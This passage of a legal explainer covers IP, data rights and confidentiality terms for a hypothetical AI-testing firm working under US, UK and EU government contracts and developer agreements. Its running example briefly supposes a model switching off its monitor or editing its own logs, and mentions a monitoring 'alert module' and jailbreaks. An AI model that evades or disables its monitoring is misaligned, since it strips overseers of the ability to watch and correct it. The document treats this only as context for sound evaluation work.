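The rules on what counts as private money are technical and easy to get wrong. Costs that a firm charges to its general overhead count as private, even though the government may help pay that overhead through the prices of its contracts. An overrun on a fixed-price contract does not count. If the $2 million contract has a fixed price and the module costs $2.3 million to develop, the firm pays the extra $300,000, but under DoD's definition this does not turn government funding into mixed funding. To get mixed funding, the firm has to plan its own contribution and keep that cost out of the government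 contract.

Officials should decide whether development was private "at the lowest practicable level", which in practice means the smallest part that the firm can sensibly separate from the rest. If the alert module is separate, the government can have unlimited rights in it and only restricted rights in the original program.

The date development finished also matters. A program counts as developed once it has run successfully and the firm has tested it enough to show that it should do its job, even if it isn't ready for sale. If the firm had a working alert module before the contract began, that version would probably stay private even if the government later paid to improve it.

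Restricted rights are narrower under the defence rules than under the civilian ones. Under the defence rules, the government may by default use the software on only one computer at a time. It may let contractors see the software for purposes such as fixing faults or overseeing a programme, but it must not let them reverse engineer the software.

DoD policy is to acquire only the data and rights the department needs and, as far as practicable, to ask for a separate price for each data or software deliverable. In negotiations, the firm can therefore ask why an agency that only wants test results needs the source code, and quote a separate price for the code if the agency insists.

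### Small-business research awards

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) funds research by small companies. Phase I awards normally test whether an idea is feasible, phase II awards develop it, and phase III covers later work that builds on the first two. A nonprofit testing group cannot receive an SBIR award itself.

SBIR is the best arrangement for a firm that wants public money to pay for a product it will later sell. During the protection period, the government may use SBIR data for its own purposes, but it needs the firm's permission to disclose them to anyone outside the government other than support contractors. So it cannot give a rival the alert module to use in competing for the next contract, even though public money paid for the whole module. The firm also does not need permission to claim copyright.

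Under the current defence rules, protection lasts 20 years from the award unless the parties later negotiate another period. Under the printed civilian clause, 52.227-20, it still ends four years after the government accepts the last deliverable. The Small Business Administration's policy directive uses 20 years, and according to Wiley, the September 2026 proposal would bring the civilian rules into line with that directive. Until a final rule takes effect, a firm with a civilian award should ask for the 20 years in writing, since the existing clause already allows an extension.

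After protection ends, the civilian clause gives the government a licence to use the data for government purposes and frees it from any duty to keep them secret.

The firm can also lose the protection early. The civilian clause covers only data that are not generally known and that the firm has not shared without a duty of confidence. If the firm published its 200 tasks, they would no longer qualify. The contract may also list certain deliverables as unrestricted, so the firm should check that the tasks are not on that list.

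If the $2 million contract builds on an earlier SBIR project, the firm should ask the agency to label it as phase III. SBIR protection also covers data from phase III work, but an agency that mistakenly used an ordinary contract would probably insert the general data clause.

### Patents under the Bayh-Dole Act

Separate rules govern patents, whichever data clause the contract contains. Under the Bayh-Dole Act and FAR clause 52.227-11, a small firm or nonprofit can keep title to an invention made under a federal research contract. An invention counts as "made" under the contract if the firm conceived it or first got it to work during the contract. If an engineer had the idea for the alert module a year before the award but first got it to work during the contract, the invention still falls under the clause. A dated, working prototype from before the contract would therefore help the firm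 on patents as well as on data rights.

To keep title, the firm has to meet several deadlines:

- It must disclose the invention to the contracting officer within two months after the inventor reports it in writing to the firm's patent staff.
- It must say in writing whether it elects to keep title within two years of that disclosure.
- It must file a patent application within one year of electing.

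A sale or an offer to sell can shorten these periods. Suppose the firm first offers the module to the second developer on 1 June 2027 and has published nothing about it. The offer may start the one-year period for filing a valid US patent application, in which case the firm must file by 1 June 2028, even if its two-year election period has not ended. The agency may also bring the election deadline forward to early April 2028. If the offer disclosed the invention without a duty of secrecy, the firm could already have lost the right to a patent outside the United States.

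A firm that misses the disclosure or election deadline can lose title if the agency asks for it. The FAR clause gives the agency 60 days to ask after it learns of the missed deadline, but the Commerce Department dropped that limit from its general Bayh-Dole regulation in 2018, so relying on it is risky. Late disclosure is worse than late election because only a firm that disclosed on time is guaranteed a free licence to use the invention if the government takes title. Otherwise, the firm might have to ask the government for permission to use its own invention.

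When the firm keeps title, the government gets much the same free, permanent licence as under a CRADA. The patent must state that the government supported the work. If the firm grants anyone an exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States, that party must agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there, unless the agency waives the requirement. How the manufacturing requirement applies to software is not obvious.

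The government also has march-in rights, which let an agency require the owner of a patented invention to license it to others. The grounds include failure to bring the invention into practical use, unmet health or safety needs, and breach of the US manufacturing rule. No agency used this power in the Act's first four decades, and a firm that is already selling its alert module has little reason to worry about it. March-in rights apply to inventions, not to copyright in code or test tasks.

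National security work carries a larger risk. An agency can use a clause that gives the government title if an intelligence authority decides this is necessary to protect its activities. A small firm or nonprofit should then get a modified version of the usual clause and can ask for an administrative review. If the invention involves classified material, the firm must go through the contracting officer before filing a patent application, and the government can delay the patent or keep it secret. Since CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, the firm should find out before work starts whether these rules could apply to its module.

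If the firm is a subcontractor, the main contractor may not demand rights in the firm's inventions in return for the subcontract. The general civilian data clause has no such ban for software, so the main contractor could still ask for the copyright in the alert module.

### Findings, reports and datasets

If the firm finds that the model switched off its monitor in 12 of the 200 new tasks, nobody owns that fact, but the firm can own the copyright in its report and perhaps in the selection and arrangement of a dataset. Until the finding becomes public, secrecy duties keep others from using it.

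The government's rights apply only to recorded information, so it has no licence to what the firm's engineers remember. If the firm delivers its report and transcripts under the general civilian clause without special terms, the government has unlimited rights in the firm's contribution to them.

A transcript may contain confidential developer material that the institute has promised to protect, so the firm should mark those passages and tell the institute about them before delivery. Otherwise, an official who sees "unlimited rights" in the contract could reasonably assume the whole file is safe to release.

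### The example under each set of rules

The table assumes that the hypothetical firm is a small business, that the contract pays the full cost of the alert module and the 200 new tasks, and that the firm marks its deliveries correctly. The developer's confidentiality terms apply in every column.

| Asset | General civilian clause | Defence clauses | SBIR award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | Firm owns it and can withhold it. If the contract requires delivery, the government gets restricted rights | Firm owns it. Restricted rights, or the firm's usual licence if the program is commercial | Firm owns it and can normally withhold it |
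| Alert module | Firm needs permission to assert copyright. Without it, the government has unlimited rights; with it, a narrower licence with no public distribution | Firm owns it, but the government has unlimited rights. With mixed funding, government purpose rights, normally for five years | Firm owns it. Government use only, for 20 years under defence rules or four under the printed civilian clause |
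| 500 old tasks | Firm owns them. Limited rights in the text, ideally with Alternate I, and restricted rights in the scoring code | Firm owns them. Limited rights in technical data and restricted rights in code | Firm owns them and can normally withhold them |
| 200 new tasks | Unlimited rights. With copyright permission, the government can still publish the text | Firm owns them, but the government has unlimited rights | Firm owns them. Same protection as the module, unless the contract lists them as unrestricted |
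| Report and transcripts | Firm may own its wording. Unlimited rights, or a copyright licence that allows publication | Firm may own its wording. Unlimited rights | SBIR protection for qualifying data, unless the contract lists them as unrestricted |
| Facts found | Nobody owns them | Nobody owns them | Nobody owns them |
| Patentable invention in the module | Firm can elect title; government gets a licence | Same | Same |

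Under the special works clause, the firm would be much worse off for the material in the second, fourth and fifth rows. It would need permission to use or release any of that material, and it could have to assign the copyright to the government.

### Expensive mistakes

Suppose the firm's engineers add the alerts by editing 60 files throughout the original program, because that might save a few weeks over building a separate module. Under the civilian clause, the firm would then have to show which code is private and which it first produced under the contract. Under the defence rules, if nobody can sensibly separate the two, the government could claim government purpose rights in the whole program, and unlimited rights after five years. The firm might then lose control of software it built with its own money.

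Keeping the module in a separate code repository would avoid most of this. The module should connect to the original program through a small, documented interface, so that the firm can deliver one without the other's source code. Engineers should also record their hours separately, because under the defence rules separating the code is enough only if the accounts show who paid for each part.

A civilian bidder may have to complete provision 52.227-15, in which it identifies the private data and software it expects to deliver. Listing material does not prove that it is private, but leaving out the original program would make a later claim that it is private harder to believe. Defence bidders traditionally attach a table of each item they want to restrict and the basis for the restriction. They can add items after the award only in limited circumstances, such as an innocent omission that would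 not have affected the choice of winner. The September proposal would bring similar tables into civilian contracts.

If the firm delivers its 500 tasks under the civilian clause without a restrictive notice, the government may treat them as if it had unlimited rights. The firm then has six months to ask for permission to add the notice, unless the government has already released the tasks without restriction. The firm must show that it left the notice off by accident and that the notice is justified, and it must accept that the government is not liable for anything it did with the tasks before the notice was added.

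The firm should use the notice in the contract rather than its own "company confidential" stamp, because the contracting officer can challenge an unauthorised marking. The firm then has 60 days to justify the marking and, if the officer rejects the justification, 90 days to sue. Under Alternate III, a copyright notice on private software creates a presumption that the government holds the software without disclosure restrictions. The firm should therefore not rely on a copyright line at the top of each file. It should add the full restricted rights notice and ask the contracting officer to confirm that the restricted rights notice prevails.

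If the contract requires only a report and an engineer uploads the whole code repository, the firm may have given the government a copy of material it could have withheld. The government can also get unlimited rights in manuals for installing, running or maintaining what the firm delivers, so the firm should not explain its secret detection method in one.

The firm should also look for clause 52.227-16, which lets the contracting officer order more data for up to three years after accepting the last deliverable. It covers anything the firm first produced or "specifically used" in the work, and the government pays only for converting, copying and delivering the data, not for their commercial value. The firm can still withhold private material where the data clause allows it, and before signing it can ask the officer to delete the words "or specifically used". Another option, Alternate V, lets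 officials or outside inspectors look at withheld material on the firm's premises, though the firm can object to an inspector who has a conflict of interest.

### How broad the government's rights should be

The government's main argument for broad rights is that taxpayers have already paid for the work. If NIST paid for the alert module and the 200 tasks, it should not have to pay for them again each time it tests a new model. Repeat payments are a serious concern for CAISI because its budget is small.

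Broad rights also keep an agency from depending on one supplier. The invented firm could raise its prices, go out of business, or be bought by one of the developers whose models it tests. If NIST can give the code to another contractor, the testing can continue. For similar reasons, civilian rules for major systems require agencies to obtain technical data developed solely with federal money when they need the data to buy supplies or services competitively in future.

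A testing firm can reply that the $2 million covered an addition to a product, not the years of private work that made the addition useful. If a competitor can get the module free and sell it, the firm will have to charge the government more at the start or turn down the contract. Large defence contractors can absorb such losses more easily than a small firm whose main asset is one program.

Test tasks give the firm a stronger argument for limiting the government's rights. Models can train on published tasks, so an agency that uses its right to publish them could make them useless as tests. NIST needs to be able to rerun the tasks and have another contractor maintain them, but it does not need to let anyone use them commercially.

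Government purpose rights with a strict duty of secrecy would meet both needs fairly well, because NIST could change suppliers and the firm could still sell to developers. But under the defence rules, the firm gets these terms by default only if it helps to pay. When the government pays for everything, it gets unlimited rights unless the parties negotiate something else.

For the same reason, the proposed civilian rules may not help every testing firm. A firm that shares the cost of an improvement would probably do better than it does now. But a firm that lets the government pay for the whole module could do worse, because today it can narrow the government's rights by getting permission to claim copyright, and the defence system has no equivalent step. The proposal allows specially negotiated licences, according to Wiley, but the hypothetical firm would need to ask for one before it signs,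 while NIST still needs something from it.

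## Ownership under British and European Union contracts

Under an ordinary US government contract, the hypothetical firm would usually own what it wrote, and the government would take a licence. Under British and European Union contracts, the buyer often owns the new material instead, and the firm needs permission to reuse its own work. Neither Britain nor the European Union has an equivalent of the Bayh-Dole Act for government purchases, so the contract usually determines who owns the patents too.

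### The British options

A contractor in Britain keeps the copyright in what it writes unless it signs the copyright over, which many government contracts require. These contracts separate "Existing IPR" (intellectual property rights that a party already had or developed outside the contract) from "New IPR", which comes from the contract work.

The UK government's *IPR Guidance Note* tells buyers to choose an owner case by case and offers four main options. The Crown owns the new material under options 1 and 2. It usually gives the supplier a broad licence to reuse the material under option 1, but permission to use it only to perform the contract under option 2. The supplier owns the new material under options 3 and 4, and the government gets a licence. Some contracts have a different list, such as the five options in *Mid Tier Schedule 06 Intellectual Property Rights* (2025), also from the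 UK government, so a firm should check an option's wording as well as its number.

The UK government's *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025) says buyers should consider supplier ownership when the Crown would gain no clear benefit from owning the new material, or when that material would be hard to separate from what the supplier already had. The second reason could help the invented firm, whose alert module extends its own program. A firm that mixes new code with old can lose control of both under the US defence rules, whereas in Britain the mixing can be a reason to let the firm own the new code. The firm would have to persuade the buyer of this before the buyer picks an option.

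Under the version of option 3 in the Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)*, the buyer's licence can pass to a replacement supplier, even if that supplier competes with the firm that owns the module.

A contract may also set a separate ownership rule for software. The UK government's *Call-Off Schedule 6 (Intellectual Property Rights and Additional Terms on Digital Deliverables)* (2021) defines "Specially Written Software" to include enhancements to commercial software, and excludes it from New IPR. Under that definition, a clause giving the firm all New IPR would not give it the alert module. Option 3 in the UK government's *Schedule 6 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025) avoids this problem by giving the supplier both New IPR and Specially Written Software.

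For complex or expensive services, the government often starts from its Model Services Contract. That contract's *Schedule 27 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025) lets the supplier keep its own know-how and trade secrets contained in specially written software. The firm could therefore lose the module's code but keep the detection method behind it.

### What the UK institute's contracts say

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has bought research through a government purchasing system for AI, in which approved suppliers compete for orders on standard terms. The system is open until February 2029, according to the Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Each order can change the standard terms, and three published orders differ on ownership.

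The most relevant contract is an order with the AI company Faculty, dated 20 December 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) gives AISI ownership of the intellectual property developed in the work and gives Faculty a perpetual licence to use it. Faculty must tell AISI before any reuse, and AISI may refuse "with reasonable justification". Faculty also agreed to pay for computing up to a certain amount, but this did not give it a share of the ownership. Under the US defence rules, a similar contribution could have narrowed the government's rights.

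The government redacted the purpose of that order, so it may not have involved testing a model. It also redacted the computing cap and the contract's start and end dates. It withheld the dates under the exemption for personal information, which does not obviously cover contract dates.

An order with the research organisation RAND Europe is stricter. Under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DPS Schedule 6* (2025), the buyer owns the intellectual property in all deliverables and makes the final decision on whether and how to publish them. RAND Europe must prepare a version for publication and an unredacted one. The ownership clause does not mention reuse by the supplier. The government redacted RAND Europe's bid and the prices, but left the ownership clause and the £350,000 maximum budget visible.

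The RAND Europe order is for tracking the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, so it is weak evidence of what AISI would offer a firm that tests secret models. But a clause worded this loosely could hurt the invented firm. If the firm delivered its original program, "all deliverables" could appear to include it. The standard terms protect existing material, but they rank below the specification that contains this clause. The firm should ask the buyer to add "except Existing IPR".

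The third order, also with Faculty, is for a survey partner on AI safeguards. The AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6* (2024) lists no special terms, so the purchasing system's Core Terms govern ownership of the work. The only clear redactions are contact names.

Those Core Terms probably give the buyer ownership of new material. The Department of Health and Social Care's *DPS Schedule 6* (2023), an order under the same version, reworded the ownership clause so that the buyer owned New IPR and the supplier could use it only to perform the contract. The rewording seems mainly intended to extend the licence to subcontractors, which suggests that the original clause was similar.

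Core Terms for other purchasing systems can be more generous to the supplier. In the Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Core Terms* (2020), written for cybersecurity services, the buyer owns New IPR, but the supplier may use it under the Open Government Licence after the contract ends. That licence allows commercial use, so the invented firm could probably sell the alert module. However, the clause excludes the buyer's confidential information, which could include the 200 tasks.

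The same cybersecurity terms give the buyer a permanent licence to use, change and sublicense the supplier's existing material so that it can use the deliverables, including deliverables from a replacement supplier. The invented firm should therefore not deliver its original program if AISI needs only the results.

The firm should also be careful about what it promises in its bid. In the AI safeguards order, any part of the supplier's bid that offers the buyer a better commercial position can override the other documents, and the buyer decides what counts as better. If the firm casually offers to "share all improvements", it could lose its rights in them.

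AISI's future contracts may use different terms. AISI has announced plans for its own multi-supplier framework for frontier AI research, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*.

### Grants, bounties and Inspect

A firm would usually keep more rights under a grant. Under the UK government's model grant agreement, the recipient owns what it creates and gives the government a free licence to use it for the funded work and other projects. Individual schemes can change this, so a firm applying for an AISI grant should check whether the offer requires it to publish its code or test tasks.

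AISI has also offered bounties for new evaluations and for software that helps models act as agents. Before entering a bounty, a firm should check who owns the entry and whether AISI can keep using it if it does not win. The firm should not submit tasks based on a secret model's failures.

AISI's own software is much easier to reuse. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a program for building and running AI evaluations, under the MIT licence. Anyone may copy, change and sell Inspect, or include it in a closed-source product, as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text with copies or substantial parts of the code. They do not have to publish their changes. The licence provides no warranty, so a firm that sells a product containing Inspect cannot expect AISI to pay if a fault in Inspect harms a customer.

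The invented firm could rewrite its 500 tasks to run in Inspect and still keep them secret. It could also build the alert module as a private add-on and charge for it. The MIT licence would not require the firm to publish the module, but a contract with AISI could give AISI ownership of the module if the firm wrote it under that contract.

If AISI owned the module and published it as part of Inspect, the firm could sell it without asking for permission again, and so could every competitor. For a firm that earns most of its money from running tests, this may be better than a private licence that it needs AISI's permission to use, but a firm that mainly sells software would lose much more.

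### The memoranda with developers

The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They mostly cover broad cooperation, such as using AI in public services, supporting research and sharing information about security. They are not legally binding and do not settle who owns an outside firm's tool or findings.

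The invented firm therefore could not rely on any of them to demand access to a model or permission to publish. They also would not be enough to protect a developer's secrets. AISI and the developers presumably have separate confidentiality terms for unreleased models.

### European Union service contracts

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In 2025 it sought contractors to help assess the risks of these models. The tender was worth €9.08 million and had six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots covered particular risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the sixth covered software for evaluating AI agents.

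In a tender notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, like the law, the European Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". A contractor could struggle to get the Commission's permission to sell such a tool to a developer, because the developer could train a model on the tests.

The Commission's standard conditions for service contracts already favour the buyer. The EU owns new material that a contractor produces specifically for it, from the moment the contractor creates it, and the contract price includes payment for those rights. The conditions give the contractor no general licence to reuse the material.

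The contractor keeps ownership of its pre-existing material but gives the EU a free, irrevocable licence to any of that material it includes in the results. The Commission may extend that licence to other contractors only for their work for the EU. A rival could therefore run the invented firm's original program for the Commission, but could not sell it to a developer.

Under the usual definition, material is pre-existing if it existed before the contractor used it to produce a result, even if the contract had already begun. The invented firm could probably keep the alert module if it built the module with its own money and outside the contract work. The firm must list all pre-existing rights in the results by the time it sends its final invoice. Agreeing the list at the start would be safer, because a firm that leaves it until the final invoice may have to argue about ownership while it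 waits to be paid.

The tender's reference number contains "OP", the European Commission's usual code for an open procedure. In an open procedure, bidders normally accept the draft contract when they submit a bid and cannot negotiate it afterwards. A firm that wants a licence to reuse its work has to ask for it during the question period before bids are due. If the Commission refuses, the firm can leave its best material out of the bid or not bid at all.

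### Articles 92 and 78 of the AI Act

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the developer's compliance with the Act when the information it has requested is not enough. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so a private firm that the developer did not choose could test the model.

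These experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The hypothetical firm's plan to sell its program to a second developer could disqualify it, even though that developer did not make the model under test. The Act does not specify whether an ordinary software sale would end a firm's independence, so the firm should disclose the sale and get an answer before signing either contract. It should also ask whether it would be an appointed expert or only a technical contractor, because Article 92's independence rule applies to appointed experts.

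Article 92 may not give the Commission access to unreleased models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission would have a stronger case for access to a non-public version of a model that the developer had already released in Europe.

Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in doing so. It specifically protects intellectual property, trade secrets and source code, with exceptions such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. The firm would have this duty even if it had never signed an NDA with the developer. Article 78 does not cover ownership, so the Commission could own the 200 new tasks and still have to keep secret what they reveal about the model.

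### The invented example in Britain and the EU

If the firm signed a British contract worded like Faculty's December 2024 order, it would keep its original program and 500 old tasks, while AISI would own the alert module and the 200 new tasks. The firm would have to notify AISI before selling the improved program to the second developer. AISI would struggle to justify a refusal if the module contained nothing about the first developer's model, but it would have a much stronger case for blocking reuse of the 200 tasks.

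The wording leaves much open to dispute. It does not specify whether the firm must give notice once or before every sale, or how quickly AISI must reply. It lets the supplier "use" the material, but a customer would also need permission to run the module. The firm should ask for the right to modify and sublicense the module, and for a term that treats AISI as having consented if it does not object within 20 working days.

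Now suppose the firm works for the AI Office under the standard conditions, testing a non-public version of a model already on the European market. The EU owns the module and the 200 tasks as soon as the firm writes them. The firm can sell the original program, but needs the Commission's permission to include the module. Rewriting the module from scratch might not remove that requirement, because the standard conditions also give the EU rights in technical solutions that the firm creates during the work.

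The table compares these results with those under the general US civilian clause, on the assumption that the public contract pays for all the new material. In every case, the developer's confidentiality terms could still block reuse.

| Question | United States | Britain, on Faculty's terms | EU, on standard conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the original program? | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Who owns the alert module? | Firm, though it needs permission to assert copyright | AISI | EU |
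| Who owns the 200 new tasks? | Firm, but the government can publish the text | AISI | EU |
| Who gets a patent on the module? | Firm, if it elects title and meets the deadlines | AISI | EU |
| Can the firm sell the improved program? | Yes | Yes, after notice, unless AISI reasonably refuses | Only with the Commission's permission |

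## What a developer's contract lets the firm reuse

A firm can own its alert module outright and still have no right to sell it. Ownership depends mainly on the contract that funds the work, but a developer that gives outsiders access to a secret model will usually want to control how they use anything they learn. The best public evidence of such terms is the appendix to OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which contains three excerpts from the company's agreements with outside groups that test its models before release.

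OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. They may come from different contracts, since two refer to a "Supplier" and the third to a "Researcher". They are also weak evidence of what other developers ask for. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who apply for special access to certain models are shown any extra programme terms before that access begins, so a firm would have to apply to read them. The programmes may not be meant for evaluators.

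### The supplier excerpts

Under the first excerpt, the supplier retains a right to use its work product for research, education and academic publication, or OpenAI licenses that right back to it. The use must not be commercial or disclose confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI must approve any publication in writing.

The second excerpt defines confidential information to include the terms of the agreement, the supplier's own work product, and whatever the supplier learns about OpenAI's business, products and technology during the work. The supplier may not use any of this, "commercially or otherwise", except to perform services for OpenAI. A supplier that writes a new test for OpenAI therefore has to treat that test as OpenAI's confidential information.

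Read literally, the second excerpt would forbid the research that the first allows. Courts usually give a specific clause priority over a general one, so the research right probably still applies. Neither excerpt has a similar exception for commercial use.

OpenAI did not publish the clause on ownership. OpenAI would not need to license work product back to a supplier that owned it, so under some of these contracts the supplier presumably transfers ownership of its work to OpenAI and gets a limited right in return. Where the supplier "retains" a right, it might own all of the work or keep only the research right.

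The definition of "Supplier Work Product" is also missing, which is the most important gap for a firm with its own tool. Some service contracts limit work product to the deliverables in the statement of work, while others include everything the supplier creates or uses in connection with the services. The invented firm's original program would be safe under the narrower definition, but under the broader one the firm could lose control of software it wrote years earlier just by running it on the developer's model.

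The second excerpt does exempt information that the supplier can show it already held, without restriction, at the time of disclosure. This should keep the original program and the 500 old tasks free of the secrecy duty, provided the firm has its dated copy. But the exemption covers only secrecy. If the contract defines work product broadly and transfers ownership of it, the firm might not get the program back by proving that it is old.

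Suppose that, in addition to its $2 million contract with the institute, the invented firm signs a direct agreement with the first developer that copies this wording. The firm could then use confidential information only to perform services for the developer. Because it is working for the institute, on a literal reading it could not use what it learns for the test it has been hired to run. The firm would need to add "or for the institute". The terms of the agreement would also be confidential, so the firm could not show them to the institute, or to a second developer that asks what restrictions it is under.

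### The researcher excerpt

The third excerpt is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. It also ends for information in a non-commercial publication if OpenAI approved the information in writing or the information came from the version of the technology that OpenAI had made generally available.

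The two years run separately for each piece of information. If an engineer receives one document on 1 March 2027 and another on 1 September, the restriction on the first ends on 1 March 2029 and the restriction on the second ends six months later. A firm that wants to rely on the limit needs a log of what it received and when. The start date is less clear for something the firm discovered itself, such as a failure that nobody at the developer knew about.

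The trade secret exception could remove much of the benefit. A developer can argue that an unfixed weakness in its model is valuable because rivals and attackers do not know about it, and is therefore a trade secret. That argument is harder to make once the developer has fixed the weakness or retired the model. The excerpt also grants no licence, so even after secrecy ends, the firm needs permission to copy any text or code that the developer owns.

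Unlike the supplier excerpt, the researcher excerpt has an exception for independent development. It applies if the recipient can document that people with no access to OpenAI's proprietary information developed the same thing without using it. To meet the no-access requirement, a firm with 40 engineers can keep some of them away from the model, but in a firm of six, everyone has probably seen the transcripts.

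A supplier without the exception may still have an argument. Suppose a second team at the invented firm, which has never seen the model, writes its own alert module. The firm could argue that this module falls outside the definition of confidential information because nobody made it in the course of the services. That would be harder to argue if the developer could point to the first team's nearly identical module.

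Ordinary customers get better terms on this point. Under OpenAI's standard services agreement of May 2025, information is not confidential if the recipient developed it without using the other side's secrets, even if its staff had access to them. It is odd that a business buying a chatbot gets this protection when a supplier testing for dangerous capabilities may not.

### What changes when the model is released

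Under the first excerpt, a model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the supplier's proposed publication date. The same finding can therefore count as confidential output of a non-public model in March but not in June, if OpenAI releases the model in between.

The definition includes versions and snapshots of a model, which limits how much the model's release helps the firm. According to OpenAI, testers have received early checkpoints (copies saved during training), and some have used "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. A developer may never release these versions. If the invented firm wrote its 200 tasks after watching a helpful-only version fail, the release of the finished product might not free those tasks for reuse. The researcher excerpt likewise exempts only results from the version that OpenAI made generally available.

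The second excerpt treats all work product as confidential and does not mention release. If the two supplier excerpts belong to one contract, a finding could still be confidential as work product after the model's release, even though it would no longer count as the output of a non-public model. The firm could argue that this reading leaves the definition of non-public models without a purpose, which courts try to avoid. That argument would help the firm publish but not sell, because neither excerpt ties the ban on commercial use to the release date.

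After release, the firm could instead open an ordinary account, run its 500 old tasks on the public model and own the outputs as a customer. It should give this work to people who did not take part in the first test. If the engineers who wrote the 200 tasks go straight to the same weakness, the developer will say, probably correctly, that they were using what they learned in confidence.

### The invented example under these terms

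The table shows how the supplier excerpts would apply to the invented example if "work product" means what the firm makes during the project, and if the firm can prove what it had before the project began.

| Asset | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | Firm can keep using and selling it | Same |
| Alert module | No sale; non-commercial research only | Probably the same |
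| 500 old tasks | Firm can reuse them, but not the model's scores or answers | Firm can also run them on the public model |
| 200 new tasks | In-house, non-commercial research only, unless the developer approves disclosure | Stronger case for publication; still no commercial use |
| Model outputs | Confidential | Stronger case for publishing outputs of the released version; outputs of other versions stay confidential |
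| Findings | Confidential | Same as for outputs |
| What staff remember | No use of specific secrets; general skill is probably free | Same, except for what has become public |

The alert module is the most serious loss, because it need not reveal how the developer's model works. It might only send a message when a model tries to edit its own logs, a sensible precaution with any model. But if the module is work product, the firm may use it commercially only in services for the first developer, so the second developer would have to buy the old version of the program.

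The excerpt requires approval before the firm publishes or discloses the 200 tasks, but not before it uses them for "research". The firm could therefore run the tasks in its own office to study, for example, whether models fail more often when a task is long. Running them to improve a product it sells would probably be commercial, even if no customer saw a task. A nonprofit can more easily meet the non-commercial condition, though one that charges developers for testing could also have to explain why its use is not commercial.

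Publication can indirectly allow commercial reuse, because information stops being confidential when it becomes public through no fault of the supplier. If the developer approves a paper that explains how the alert module detects tampering, anyone may then use the method, including the firm. This doesn't necessarily free the code, so if the developer owns the module, the firm might have to write a new one from the published description. Publication works badly for test tasks, which lose much of their value when they become public.

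The developer's terms can also conflict with the ownership rules in the government contract. Under the UK AI Security Institute's December 2024 terms with Faculty, the institute owns new material. If the hypothetical firm signs those terms and also promises its work product to the developer, it has promised the same module to both. In the United States, the firm would usually own the module and could transfer it, but the developer would take it subject to the government's licence.

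### Engineers who work for two developers

The excerpts restrict what a firm can do with information, but they do not stop it from working for a rival developer or sending the same engineers. An engineer who tests two companies' models therefore has to keep their secrets separate in her mind.

Other documents may add restrictions. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, require a supplier to name everyone who will work on an engagement at least 15 days before it starts. Nobody named may provide similar services to another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. The document refers throughout to customers and their systems, so it seems to be mainly for consultants who install OpenAI's products for clients. A testing firm should ask whether it applies.

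This restriction is fairly narrow. It covers individuals rather than the whole firm, and only overlapping work, so an engineer could finish with one developer in April and start with another in May. A small testing firm could still lose business because of it. If only one person understands the detection engine in the invented firm's monitor, the firm cannot serve two developers at once without approval.

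OpenAI's supplier code of conduct, updated in October 2026, applies to all suppliers and covers testing and evaluations. Suppliers must disclose conflicts of interest, which would probably include a contract with a rival. The code also bars the use of OpenAI data or work products for "model training, reuse, or retention". On its own, that phrase would forbid almost everything in the research excerpt, but it appears in a paragraph about AI tools and outside providers and may be meant only for them. The code supplements the supplier's contract, so the firm should ask for a sentence confirming that its negotiated reuse rights prevail.

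The same paragraph requires OpenAI to approve any AI tool that processes its data. Monitoring programs often use a language model to read transcripts and flag suspicious behaviour. If the invented firm's monitor sends transcripts to the second developer's model, the firm could breach this rule as soon as it starts testing, before it tries to sell anything.

These duties may not appear in the contract a firm signs, because a contract can incorporate policy documents by reference. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, for example, become part of the agreement with each supplier they apply to. The firm should ask for a copy of every policy the contract mentions and have the contract state which dated version applies.

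Assigning separate teams is also not enough if they share a code repository, because the team serving the second developer would have access to the alert module as soon as the first team committed it. Someone who knows both sets of restrictions should approve each transfer of code between the two projects.

### Clauses that would change the answer

The most valuable change is an exception for the firm's tool. It should list the original program and the 500 tasks in a schedule, with version numbers and file hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters a file). It should also cover improvements, because an exception limited to what the firm already had would leave out the alert module. A workable version would give the firm every improvement to the listed tool, except any part that contains or reveals the developer's confidential information. The firm could then sell the module, and only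 the 200 tasks would remain in dispute.

An independent-development clause is more modest, and most commercial NDAs have one. The version in OpenAI's customer agreement would suit the invented firm better than the one in the researcher excerpt, because it depends on whether people used the information, not whether they could have seen it.

A residuals clause goes further by letting the recipient use general ideas and know-how that its staff remember without looking anything up. If an engineer learned that models often misbehave when given signs that nobody reads the logs, she could use that when designing the next monitor.

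Developers have good reason to dislike a broad residuals clause, because a jailbreak can be a single, easily remembered sentence, and the clause could allow the firm to use it for a rival. The firm could offer to exclude prompts, specific failures, model internals and anything that someone memorised deliberately. The clause would then cover little more than ordinary professional skill, which the law generally lets people take with them, but the firm wouldn't have to prove that in court.

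A residuals clause that applies to both sides also carries a risk for the firm. The developer's engineers will watch the monitor operate, and the clause could let them rebuild its detection method from memory.

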